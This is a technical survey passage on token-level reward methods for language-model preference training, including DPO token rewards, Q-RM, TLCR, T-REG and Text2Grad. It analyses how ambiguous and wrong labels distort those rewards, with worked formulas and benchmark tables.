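DPO trains on a fixed set of responses. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) presents Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which first trains a model with DPO, then uses that model's log ratios as token rewards to train on new responses with PPO. The paper proves that a theoretical version of RTO is sample-efficient and reports significant improvements over its baselines.

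It isn't obvious why a second round of training should help. If PPO applies a drift penalty with the same β, the token reward and the penalty combine into

β × log(p_DPO / p₀) − β × log(p / p₀) = −β × log(p / p_DPO)

where p_DPO is the DPO model's probability. On average this can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy copies the DPO model. Any further gain has to come from a weaker penalty, an additional reward or a DPO model larger than the policy. Halving the penalty makes the best policy go further in the direction DPO took. If DPO had lowered "1918" from 50% to 20%, the best policy would lower it to about 6%. The same amplification would apply to a change that DPO got wrong.

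Chen, Yang and colleagues tested DPO's token rewards as a baseline for their own method, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM). They blame the errors in DPO's rewards on two features. A single model has to generate text and judge it, although a confident token can be wrong, and dividing by the reference model's probability can produce outliers. Q-RM is a separate model that never has to write anything. It outputs a number Z for each token in its context, and training compares averages:

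P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(β × (average Z in preferred − average Z in rejected) − γ)

β is 0.2 and γ, a fixed margin, is 2. Reinforcement learning then treats Z as the total reward to expect after the token. PPO subtracts a critic's estimate from it to get the advantage.

The derivation of this objective starts from probabilities, as DPO's does, but then assumes that the best model gives one token at each position a probability near 1, and replaces a term that varies between positions with the constant γ. This simplifies training but removes a constraint. In DPO, a token can gain probability only if other possible tokens at the same position lose it. Moving a point of Z from "1818" to "Mary" leaves Q-RM's loss unchanged, because the average stays the same. The proof that Z tracks the expected reward applies to the ideal model, and minimizing the loss isn't enough to produce that model.

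The results are nonetheless strong. In the table below, the policy is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward models all start from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH contains competition problems. The AlpacaEval column gives win rates, with standard errors of about 1.4 points.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the policy itself | 68.2% | 29.8% | 25.1% |
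| PPO, one reward per response | 66.3% | 27.2% | 24.5% |
| PPO, DPO token rewards | 68.7% | 27.4% | 25.6% |
| PPO, Q-RM | 72.2% | 33.0% | 27.2% |
| REINFORCE, one reward per response | 67.6% | 29.6% | 26.4% |
| REINFORCE, DPO token rewards | 68.5% | 26.6% | 24.3% |
| REINFORCE, Q-RM | 72.1% | 34.5% | 29.3% |

DPO's token rewards helped PPO a little on GSM8K and hardly at all on MATH. With REINFORCE, they lowered the MATH and AlpacaEval results. On MATH, both versions did worse than training the policy with DPO. These tests used a rival's implementation of the general idea, not RTO itself, but they suggest that reusing DPO's rewards doesn't always improve results.

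Q-RM was best in nearly every comparison. One exception was AlpacaEval with PPO, where an older method that also averages token scores did better, winning 28.9% of the time. On GSM8K, Q-RM matched the accuracy of whole-response rewards with about a twelfth of the training samples. On MATH, it reached 31.6%, while a reward model trained on human labels for each step of a solution reached 28.2%. The two learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. For the mathematics tasks, Q-RM's preference pairs came from checking final answers, not from raters.

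Chen, Yang and colleagues also measured how often each reward model ranked the better of two GSM8K solutions higher. The whole-response model and the DPO model both did this more often than Q-RM, but training with them produced worse policies, so ranking accuracy was a poor guide to how useful the rewards were in training.

### A preference at every token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, go a step further and assume that a preference exists at each position. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization, applies the Bradley-Terry model to the t-th token of each response:

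P(token t of preferred beats token t of rejected) = σ(S of the first − S of the second)

S is the value of the token in its own context, which the method defines as either the expected total reward or the advantage under the reference policy. In its simplest form, the loss is the average over positions of −log σ(mₜ), where

mₜ = token reward in preferred − token reward in rejected + cₜ

The method uses DPO's token rewards. The correction cₜ accounts for the different text before each of the two tokens. If the preferred response is already ahead at that point, its next token shouldn't get credit for the whole lead. One version of the method estimates cₜ with a small extra network, and the other calculates it from how far the policy has moved from the reference policy in each context. The experiments replace the logarithmic loss with a related one that has an adjustable parameter.

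The assumption works well for the *Frankenstein* pair, where the first tokens to differ are the two years. But responses rarely line up like this. Suppose the rejected answer is "It was written by Mary Shelley in 1918". The sixth position compares "1818" with "Shelley", and the seventh compares the end marker with "in". The loss covers only the positions up to the length of the shorter response, so the wrong year, in the eighth position, is left out. The model instead learns that "Mary" is a better opening than "It", a comparison no rater made.

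Nguyen and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model that minimises their loss recovers the best policy at every token. The proof takes as given the token preferences and a rule that multiplies them to get the preference between longer stretches of text. This rule gives strange results when two answers share an opening. Identical tokens have a 50% chance of beating each other, so if five of them are followed by a year that wins 95% of the time, the 1818 answer has only about a 3% chance of being preferred. That figure could be the chance of winning at every position, but a rater's choice between two answers doesn't record that. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate, and say that it doesn't treat the overall label as a hard verdict on each token and that the correction term limits the mismatch between local and overall quality.

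Models trained with this method averaged higher than those trained with DPO on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5% with the advantage version, 66.2% with DPO and 67.9% with the best of the other methods. Mistral 7B averaged 61.0% with the version based on expected reward and 59.3% with DPO. On 200 prompts about helpful and harmless dialogue, two language models acting as judges preferred the method's answers most often, though these were shorter than the competitors'. The two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on average. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the token-level loss matters more than how cₜ is estimated.

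### Dependence on wording

DPO's token rewards add up to a score for the whole response, so a DPO model can also serve as a reward model. This is called an implicit reward model, while an ordinary reward model with a score head is called explicit. Even with the same starting model, data and loss, implicit models usually rank unseen responses less accurately than explicit ones. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause.

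They first ruled out a popular explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%, even though the implicit model couldn't produce a single valid route.

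Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on one pair changes the score of some other response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the hidden states fixed and let only the final layer learn. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where h is the hidden state at the end of a response. A new response gains if its hidden state resembles that of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should gain too.

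For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the training responses. Each pairing multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p(new token in the training context) − p(training token in the new context) + overlap of the two sets of probabilities

Suppose the preferred response contains "wrote", and in both contexts the model is equally likely to choose "wrote" or "authored". The overlap is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. For a new response with "wrote", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5, and for one with "authored" it is −0.5. Training on the preferred response thus lowers the reward of the synonym by as much as it raises the reward of the original word, because making one word more likely makes the other less likely.

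In a further simplified case, where every response is a single token, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model ranks pairs of tokens absent from its training data no better than chance, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

A small experiment showed an even larger effect. The researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models were still right every time, but implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrase, as expected from the negative coefficients.

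Larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and updated all their weights. The table gives average accuracy at ranking pairs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
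| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but those trained on chat did 10 points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain that advantage, and they expect factors besides wording to affect how both kinds of model generalise. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not eliminate the gap between the two kinds. This is evidence that the reference model isn't the main problem, at least for whole-response scores, although Chen, Yang and colleagues had blamed it for outliers in individual token rewards.

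The experiments measure whole responses, so they bear only indirectly on token rewards. An implicit model's score is the sum of its token rewards, so if it ranks two paraphrases wrongly, at least some of those rewards are wrong, but the ranking doesn't show which ones. The finding also limits what the altered salary summary can prove. Replacing "38k" with "250k" made the summary false, but it also replaced an expected word with an unusual one, and either change could explain the low reward.

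## Token labels written by language models

The salary example tested DPO's token rewards by putting errors into a correct summary. *TLCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) instead has GPT-4 repair a response that a rater rejected, and uses the repairs to determine which tokens count as good or bad.

### From an edit to a reward

TLCR, short for Token-Level Continuous Reward, has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both responses, and learns which one the rater preferred. It works out why, then rewrites the rejected response with as few changes as possible.
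2. A program finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the rejected response into the edited one. Tokens that the edit removed or replaced get the label "negative", tokens that it put in get "positive", and all others get "neutral".
3. A second model, the discriminator, learns to predict these labels from the prompt and the response up to that token. Its output D is the probability that the token is positive, and its training target for neutral tokens is 0.5.
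4. During PPO, each token receives the reward 2D − 1, which runs from −1 to 1.

For the *Frankenstein* pair, GPT-4 would presumably change only the year:

| Token | Label | Target for D | Reward if D hits the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary", "Shelley", "wrote", "it", "in" | neutral | 0.5 | 0 |
| "1918" (rejected response) | negative | 0 | −1 |
| "1818" (edited response) | positive | 1 | +1 |
| End marker | neutral | 0.5 | 0 |

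A less confident discriminator gives a milder reward. If D is 0.2 for "1918", the reward is −0.6.

The labels match the reader's judgments of the years, but "Shelley" gets 0, the neutral label, although it answers the question. A 0 only means that GPT-4 did not change the token. The example is also unusual in that the edited response is identical to the preferred one. Two responses usually differ in many places, so the edited version is normally a third text that no rater has compared with anything.

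RED, SCAR and attention-based credit all divide up a response's overall score, which leaves the best policy unchanged because the total stays the same. TLCR has no overall score to divide, so a response's total reward is the sum of its token rewards.

### TLCR's results and the role of length

Yoon and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on people's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. The discriminator started from the same model. GPT-4 scored the trained policies on MT-Bench:

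| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 3.90 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| PPO, one reward per response | 4.68 |
| PPO, one reward per response, learned from GPT-4's edits | 4.21 |
| PPO, token rewards fixed at −1, 0 or +1 | 4.89 |
| PPO, TLCR | 5.04 |

These are averages of three runs with no reported spread, so the gap of 0.15 between fixed and continuous rewards is hard to interpret. The gap was clearer on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 preferred TLCR's answers to those from fixed rewards 60.8% of the time and to those from ordinary PPO 77.2% of the time. TLCR also scored 4.13 on the reward model that ordinary PPO was trained to maximise, close to PPO's 4.28, while fixed token rewards scored 3.04.

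For the fourth row, a whole-response reward model was trained on the same edits, with each edited response and its original as an ordinary preference pair, to test whether GPT-4's rewriting is enough by itself. The result was worse than with the raters' original pairs, so the gain seems to come from labelling the tokens. However, GPT-4 wrote the labels and also judged both benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. A small panel of people also favoured TLCR's responses.

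When Yoon and colleagues also trained without negative rewards, the responses grew longer, because an extra token could add to the total reward but never reduce it. Removing the positive rewards instead made responses shorter, since an extra token could then only reduce the total or leave it unchanged. In both runs the policy drifted far from its starting point.

Keeping both signs weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. If the discriminator gives harmless filler a D of 0.52, each filler token adds 0.04 to the reward. A hundred of them add 4, while replacing "1918" with "1818" adds only 2. The labels therefore still reward padding, though the drift penalty may outweigh the gain.

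A method for generating search queries has the same weakness by design. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, skip the editing and ask Llama 3 70B to score each word of a query against the user's search history. Relevant words get 2 and irrelevant words get 1, so even irrelevant words add to the total. They therefore multiply the rewards by a factor that falls towards zero beyond a suggested length. Every token in a word gets the word's score, however the model splits the word into tokens. Llama 70B also judged the results, and it rated their policy's queries relevant 2–4% more often than those from ordinary PPO.

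### Editing without the preferred response

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose a similar method in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*. Their abstract says that they "ask annotators to minimally edit less preferred responses". Claude-2 made these edits in the experiments, although the abstract's wording suggests human annotators and the method would also allow them. Unlike GPT-4 in TLCR, Claude-2 was given only the less preferred response.

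The paper's figure shows how one correction can require another edit. The original response names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edited version replaces iron with aluminium, which also requires rewriting a later sentence that linked iron to the Earth's magnetic field. That sentence was true, but its words are now among those that training should penalise. The misspellings "minermal" and "ricks" remain in the edited version. They may be slips in the figure itself, but under this method they would count as unchanged text.

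As with Q-RM, the reward model outputs a number for each token, and training compares the two responses' averages. Even in the *Frankenstein* pair, comparing averages can't show whether the credit belongs to the year or to the end marker, which follows a different year in each response. Xu and colleagues assume that unchanged tokens keep the same reward, and they acknowledge having no rigorous proof that their allocation works. TLCR avoids this ambiguity about credit by giving every token its own target.

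With LLaMA-7B as the policy and Claude as the judge, the edited data and token rewards together produced a 51.6% win rate against an older OpenAI model. The edited data with one reward per response produced 51.2%, and ordinary PPO 46.5%. Each figure has an uncertainty of 1.8 points. So almost all of the gain came from the edits rather than the token rewards, the reverse of Yoon and colleagues' finding. Xu and colleagues took the PPO figure from an earlier paper, which makes that comparison loose but doesn't affect the one between their own two models. Token rewards did cut the time PPO needed from four hours to two.

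### Better and worse prompts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, need neither edits nor a stronger model. They show the reference policy a question and an answer, with an instruction to rewrite the answer so that it is better. A second prompt asks for a worse version. The model never writes either one. T-REG only measures how probable each token of the original answer would be as part of each rewrite:

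token reward = p(better) / (p(better) + p(worse)) − 0.5

The result lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose "1918" has a probability of 0.1 under the "better" prompt and 0.6 under the "worse" one. Its reward is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) − 0.5, or about −0.36. A word that both rewrites would keep, such as "Shelley", gets a reward of about zero.

T-REG does not train on these rewards alone, because they may be wrong. It adds them to DPO as a regulariser, an extra term that nudges training towards certain solutions:

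loss = DPO loss − α × w × Σ (β × token reward × log p)

The sum covers the tokens of both responses, p is the policy's probability for the token, and α sets the strength of the extra term. The weight w is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair, so the extra term shrinks as DPO learns the preference. DPO's own loss depends only on each response's total, so even a modest extra term can strongly influence how that total is divided among its tokens.

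The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second row is the method from *DPO Meets PPO*.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0% | 35.9% |
| PPO with DPO's token rewards | 49.2% | 37.6% |
| T-REG | 50.8% | 40.3% |
| T-REG, with DPO's token rewards in the extra term | 49.8% | 36.9% |
| T-REG, without the weight w | 48.0% | 35.1% |

The prompted rewards helped most on Arena-Hard, and only when the weight was used. With Gemma-2-9B, T-REG raised DPO's results from 68.9% to 70.3% and, on Arena-Hard, from 58.6% to 60.2%, but PPO with DPO's token rewards reached 63.1% on Arena-Hard. Zhou and colleagues show three examples in which T-REG corrected a token reward to which DPO had given the wrong sign, but they say they have no quantitative measure of the rewards' accuracy.

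### Whose judgement a label records

An edit can contain far more information than the rater's single bit, because it specifies which words to remove and what to replace them with. The language model supplies all of the extra information.

GPT-4's labels draw partly on factual knowledge, such as the year *Frankenstein* came out, and partly on convention. One of TLCR's examples penalises "samoosa", apparently as a misspelling of "samosa", although it is the usual spelling in South Africa. The labels also depend on a guess about the rater's reasons. Suppose the preferred response had been "Mary Shelley's Gothic novel of 1818, about a scientist who creates a living being". The rater may have chosen it for the correct date, the description of the plot or the style. GPT-4 could make different edits that are all consistent with that choice but produce different labels. If it changes only the year,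 the labels attribute the choice to the date. If it also adds the plot, a dozen new tokens are labelled positive.

A TLCR label records GPT-4's explanation of a human choice. GPT-4 can see which response the rater chose, which limits the explanations it can give, but nobody asks the rater whether the explanation is right. The discriminator's reported accuracy of 81.4% measures agreement with GPT-4's labels, so it can't reveal a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently.

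In Xu and colleagues' method, the preference only determines which response Claude-2 edits, and the labels record the edits it made to improve that response. T-REG's labels come from the policy itself, prompted with Zhou and colleagues' criteria for a better answer: helpfulness, correctness, coherence and brevity. Preferences still affect training through DPO's loss, but in the T-REG experiments a reward model called ArmoRM chose the preferred responses, so no person compared the pairs.

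### Critiques and users' replies

Later methods changed both the form of the labels and their source. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses single responses and needs no preference pairs. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and then marks the good and poor passages that the critique mentions. Tokens in good passages get +1, those in poor passages get −1, and the rest get 0. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learns to write both the critique and the marks.

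On four measures of coding ability, Text2Grad averaged 66.1% when GPT-4o wrote a critique before marking passages, but 59.2% when it marked them without reasoning first. PPO averaged 62.5%. In summarization, when the labels covered about 70% of tokens instead of 30%, many fell on function words such as "the", and ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, dropped from 0.291 to 0.196. PPO scored 0.262.

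The smaller model reproduced GPT-4o's labels imperfectly. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens it penalised were ones GPT-4o had marked as poor, and it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as poor. For code, the figures were 84% and 71%. Wang and colleagues argue that missing a bad token does less harm than giving a token the wrong sign, but most of the smaller model's penalties on general questions did not match GPT-4o's labels. Text2Grad still beat PPO on general questions, by 34.7% to 32.4% on AlpacaEval.

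*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen-Plus, to interpret replies that software engineers wrote to a coding assistant during their daily work. After a reply such as "no, revert it", Qwen-Plus labels the assistant's previous turn negative, and every token in that turn gets the same label. Qwen-Plus must quote the words that justify each label, choose neutral when in doubt, and record separately whether the user's complaint was fair. The labels record a model's interpretation of a person's judgement, but they are far coarser than TLCR's. Of the labelled turns, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

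Most tokens in a rejected turn seem worth learning from. When the team trained a model to imitate the conversations, giving the tokens in negative turns a weight of 0.8 raised its average on three coding benchmarks from 41.8% to 44.4%. A weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving those tokens out lowered it to 37.2%. A preference loss applied to whole turns worked better, raising the score on SWE-bench Verified, one of the three benchmarks, from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8%. That method still trains the model to imitate neutral turns, which makes their tokens more likely, whereas TLCR gives neutral tokens a reward of zero.

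### Contrasts with known answers

Other successors keep T-REG's comparison of probabilities but replace its vague instructions with specific information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) has a model answer a question, shows it feedback on its answer, and measures how much the feedback changes the probability of each token in that answer. The signal comes from tests or correct answers more often than from preferences.

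Knowing the answer also changes a model's style. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a model a correct solution shifted style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" about three times as much as numbers and mathematical symbols. It therefore compares the effect of showing a correct solution with that of showing a wrong one in the same format, which cancels much of the change in style. *CEPO* (Heakl, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) likewise favours tokens that the right answer makes more likely and the wrong answer makes less likely. In *RLCSD*, training makes a response more or less likely depending on a check of its final answer, and the token scores change only the size of that adjustment.

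There is a good reason to expect such contrasts to work. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, start from an identity that follows from Bayes' rule:

log(P(token | success) / P(token | failure)) = log-odds of success after the token − log-odds before it

If the undated answer in the running example counts as a success, the chance of success is 76% before "in" and 70% after it. The token "in" therefore scores about −0.31, a small penalty much like its negative advantage. But the identity requires the token's true probabilities among successful and failed responses. A model given a hint, or an instruction to write something better, may produce quite different probabilities.

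In one experiment, a language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible wrong one for each attempt at a set of competition mathematics problems, and gpt-oss-20b scored the attempt's tokens under both explanations. Correct solutions had a higher average score than wrong ones 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Five ways of training with the scores gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, while GRPO with one reward per solution reached 64.2%.

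The result was very different in biology, where Qwen3-8B saw the correct answer instead of a written explanation. The scores ranked correct responses above wrong ones 81–92% of the time, and training improved accuracy on new questions by 27–28%. The two experiments used different models, subjects, hints and training methods, so they don't show which of these differences made the scores informative.

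## How ambiguous and wrong labels distort token rewards

Every method described so far learns from labels that record either a rater's choice or a language model's edit. Some of these labels are wrong, and others are ambiguous because no single label can be right for a word that is good in one continuation and bad in another. The damage to token rewards depends partly on how many labels are bad, but more on whether the bad ones occur at random.

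### Where bad labels come from

Raters sometimes choose the wrong response. Someone who doesn't know when *Frankenstein* came out might pick the answer with 1918 over the one with 1818, and training would then reward the wrong year. Raters also have to choose between answers that are equally good, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats these arbitrary choices like any others.

A correct choice can also distort token rewards. A rater is right to reject "Mary Shelley wrote it in 1918", but the rejected answer names the right author. If the preferred answer is worded differently enough that the shared words no longer cancel, DPO makes "Mary Shelley" less likely along with the wrong year. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) counts such tokens as noise, as well as the weak passages in preferred responses that DPO makes more likely.

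Labels derived from edits can penalise the wrong word. Suppose the rejected answer is "Mary Wollstonecraft wrote it", which names the author's mother. GPT-4 could replace "Wollstonecraft" with "Shelley". It could also insert "Shelley" after "Wollstonecraft", because the author's full name was Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley. Both edits are minimal because each changes one word. Under TLCR's labelling rule, the first edit penalises "Wollstonecraft", while the second leaves every word of the wrong answer neutral. When a response is wrong because it omits something, there may be no token to penalise.

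The program that compares the two texts can also find different sets of edits that are equally short. One response in *TLCR* lists the first ten prime numbers and then repeats the sentence three times. Deleting the first three copies takes as many edits as deleting the last three, but it would put negative labels on the first copy, the only useful one. The trained discriminator correctly rewarded the first copy and penalised the repeats.

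The token "Wollstonecraft" is also ambiguous, because it is right if "Shelley" comes next and wrong if "wrote" does. TLCR's discriminator reads only the text up to the token, so it can't distinguish the two cases. A similar problem affects labels for reasoning steps. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), some steps get a positive label even though very few of the continuations sampled from them reach the right answer, perhaps because the model later corrected itself. In training, these steps act like bad steps with flipped labels.

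### What a reward of zero can mean

To bring its output D close to the target p (1 for positive, 0.5 for neutral, 0 for negative), TLCR's discriminator minimises

loss = −p × log D − (1 − p) × log(1 − D)

Over many labels for the same token after the same text, the average loss is lowest when D equals the average target. A neutral label counts as half a positive one, so with ample data

D = P(positive) + ½ × P(neutral)

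The token reward is 2D − 1. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, it simplifies to

reward = P(positive) − P(negative)

This difference is the same for some very different tokens:

| Token | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wrote" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| A joke that divides opinion | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 |
| A date that GPT-4 often adds | 50% | 50% | 0% | +0.5 |

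Yoon and colleagues interpret a D of 0.5 as an ambiguous contribution that gives the policy no immediate reason to change. That is correct for "wrote", and for the joke it may be a reasonable compromise between people who like it and people who don't. But if the joke works in some settings and falls flat in others, and the text so far doesn't reveal which, a reward of 0 hides how much the choice to include it matters. A discriminator with separate outputs for positive, neutral and negative could tell "wrote" from the joke using the same labels. TLCR's variant with fixed rewards discards more information because it rounds the reward to 0 whenever D is between 0.4 and 0.6. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their discriminator is biased because good human preference is ambiguous.

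The text before a token also limits which labels the token can get. If GPT-4 always corrects "1918", text containing that mistake appears only in rejected responses, where every label is neutral or negative. A discriminator that fitted the labels perfectly would never reward anything written after the mistake, even if it was true. The actual discriminator seems able to reward accurate text after a mistake. One response to a question about the chief executive of Mars begins "Since 2008, it has been Grant F. Reid". The discriminator penalised "08", the wrong part of the year, but rewarded the accurate words that followed.

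### Errors in token labels

Leave neutral labels aside for the moment, and let q be the proportion of a token's labels that should be positive. Its reward should then be 2q − 1. Now suppose the labeller turns a proportion a of the positive labels into negative ones, and a proportion b of the negative labels into positive ones. The discriminator learns from what is left:

proportion labelled positive = q × (1 − a) + (1 − q) × b

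reward = (1 − a − b) × (2q − 1) + (b − a)

If both error rates equal e, the last term disappears and the reward is (1 − 2e) × (2q − 1). Errors of 20% shrink every reward to 60% of its proper size, and no reward changes sign unless the error rate passes 50%. The drift penalty stays the same size, so it has more influence relative to the rewards. With TLCR's β of 0.1, multiplying all rewards by 0.6 has the same effect on the best policy as raising β to about 0.17.

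Unequal error rates are worse because they can reverse the sign of a reward. If a token should be labelled positive 60% of the time, its reward should be +0.2. But if the labeller flips 30% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones, the proportion labelled positive is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the reward is −0.08. Training then discourages a token that is good more often than not. At these error rates, the same happens to every token whose reward should be between 0 and about +0.33.

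The problem is the term b − a, here −0.2, which is added to the reward of every token of this kind regardless of its quality. It also accumulates over a response, like the small rewards for filler described earlier. Fifty such tokens lower the total reward by 10 points, so the policy can gain by writing less. An editor told to repair a rejected response looks for faults, so there is no particular reason to expect equal rates from it.

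Errors can involve neutral labels too. If GPT-4 overlooks 40% of the wrong dates, the reward for "1918" weakens from −1 to −0.6, a fairly harmless mistake. A needless edit does more damage because it penalizes tokens that should be neutral, as when Claude-2 rewrote a true sentence about iron and the Earth's magnetic field.

Random errors also make training noisier. For a simple model that has already found the correct solution, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* derives the average squared size of the next update, which is proportional to

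q × (1 − q) × (1 − 4e) + e

A step that is always good has a q of 1, so training on clean labels would leave it unchanged. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the expression is 0.1 instead of 0, and training keeps changing a step the model had already learned, though more data averages this out.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tests a one-sided error by replacing 5% to 20% of the correct solutions in a training set with faulty ones still labeled "correct". The model tended to get worse at finding wrong steps as this proportion rose. The labels applied to whole solutions, though, so the experiment tests the formula above only indirectly.

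### Errors in pair labels

Pair labels go through the logistic function, so errors affect them differently. Suppose raters with perfect attention would prefer one response 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry score gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If 10% of the labels then flip at random, the recorded preference is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the gap that fits the data is log(0.82/0.18), or 1.52. The loss is proportionally greater for clearer preferences:

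| True preference | True gap | Recorded preference | Fitted gap | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 80% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 | 46% |

However bad a response is, one label in ten will favour it, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.20.

This ceiling distorts credit within a response. Suppose a wrong author and a wrong date each lower an answer's reward by 2.20 points, and both together lower it by 4.39. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, either error alone appears to lower the reward by 1.52, but both together appear to lower it by only 2.09. Correcting the date in an answer with both errors therefore seems to gain just 0.58 points. Deleting or replacing one part at a time would make both errors look minor. Shapley values would give each error about 1.05, less than half its true effect. The reward model would also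 appear to contain an interaction between the author and the date, when the pattern comes only from raters' mistakes.

If the flips are random and their rate is known, calculating (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 recovers the original 0.9. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that in one pair out of ten, the better response is the one with the correct date, and that raters get all of those pairs wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is still 10%, but the errors reverse the rewards for dates and leave the others intact, rather than shrinking every reward a little. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only reinforce the mistake. The reward model's accuracy wouldn't reveal it either, because a model that had learned to prefer wrong dates would predict the raters' choices perfectly.

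Preference datasets sometimes contain large systematic errors. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had a bug in its scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and that people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, it took 33%. By the formula above, a 90% preference loses half its gap when about 19% of labels are swapped. Accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.9 percentage points for DeBERTa with 10% of the labels swapped.

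Concentrating the errors changed the picture. The table shows how often DeBERTa ranked a test pair differently from the version trained on the original labels:

| Labels swapped | Rankings that changed |
|---|---|
| 10% at random | 11% |
| 30% at random | 20% |
| 30%, in the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, in the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage as randomising every label. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most of what a reward model learns. That holds when labels are correct, because a pair with a score gap of 0 produces a gradient on the scores about ten times as large as a pair with a gap of 3. But a wrong label on the pair with a gap of 3 produces a gradient nearly twice as large as any label on the tied pair, so the loss function alone would predict the opposite result. How the network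 generalises from the remaining pairs must also matter.

A model trained on random preference labels still tended to give longer responses higher scores. As the proportion of swapped labels rose from 0 to 30%, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50%, which makes the labels random, the rank correlation was 0.39. A method that divides such scores among tokens would tend to reward extra text regardless of what it says. When Wu used the model trained on random labels to choose the best of up to 64 responses, that model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising, but by the scores of the model trained on the original labels, the choices were no better than random.

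Language models that label tokens can make both kinds of error. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes combining several critiques of the same text from one model, which reduces variance compared with a single critique. This should help if the model's date for *Frankenstein* varies between critiques, but not if it consistently gives 1918, because every critique will then mark the wrong token.

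### Finding bad pairs by preference strength

Developers can look for bad pairs without relabelling them by checking whether reward models trained on the labels agree with them. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same dialogue dataset, each in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over the ten models. Preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the label.

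Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one pair with a strength of −5.86, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently, and the preferred response was "That's a tough one" while the rejected one gave sensible advice. A pair in which both responses asked what kind of running programme the user wanted had a strength of 0.0027.

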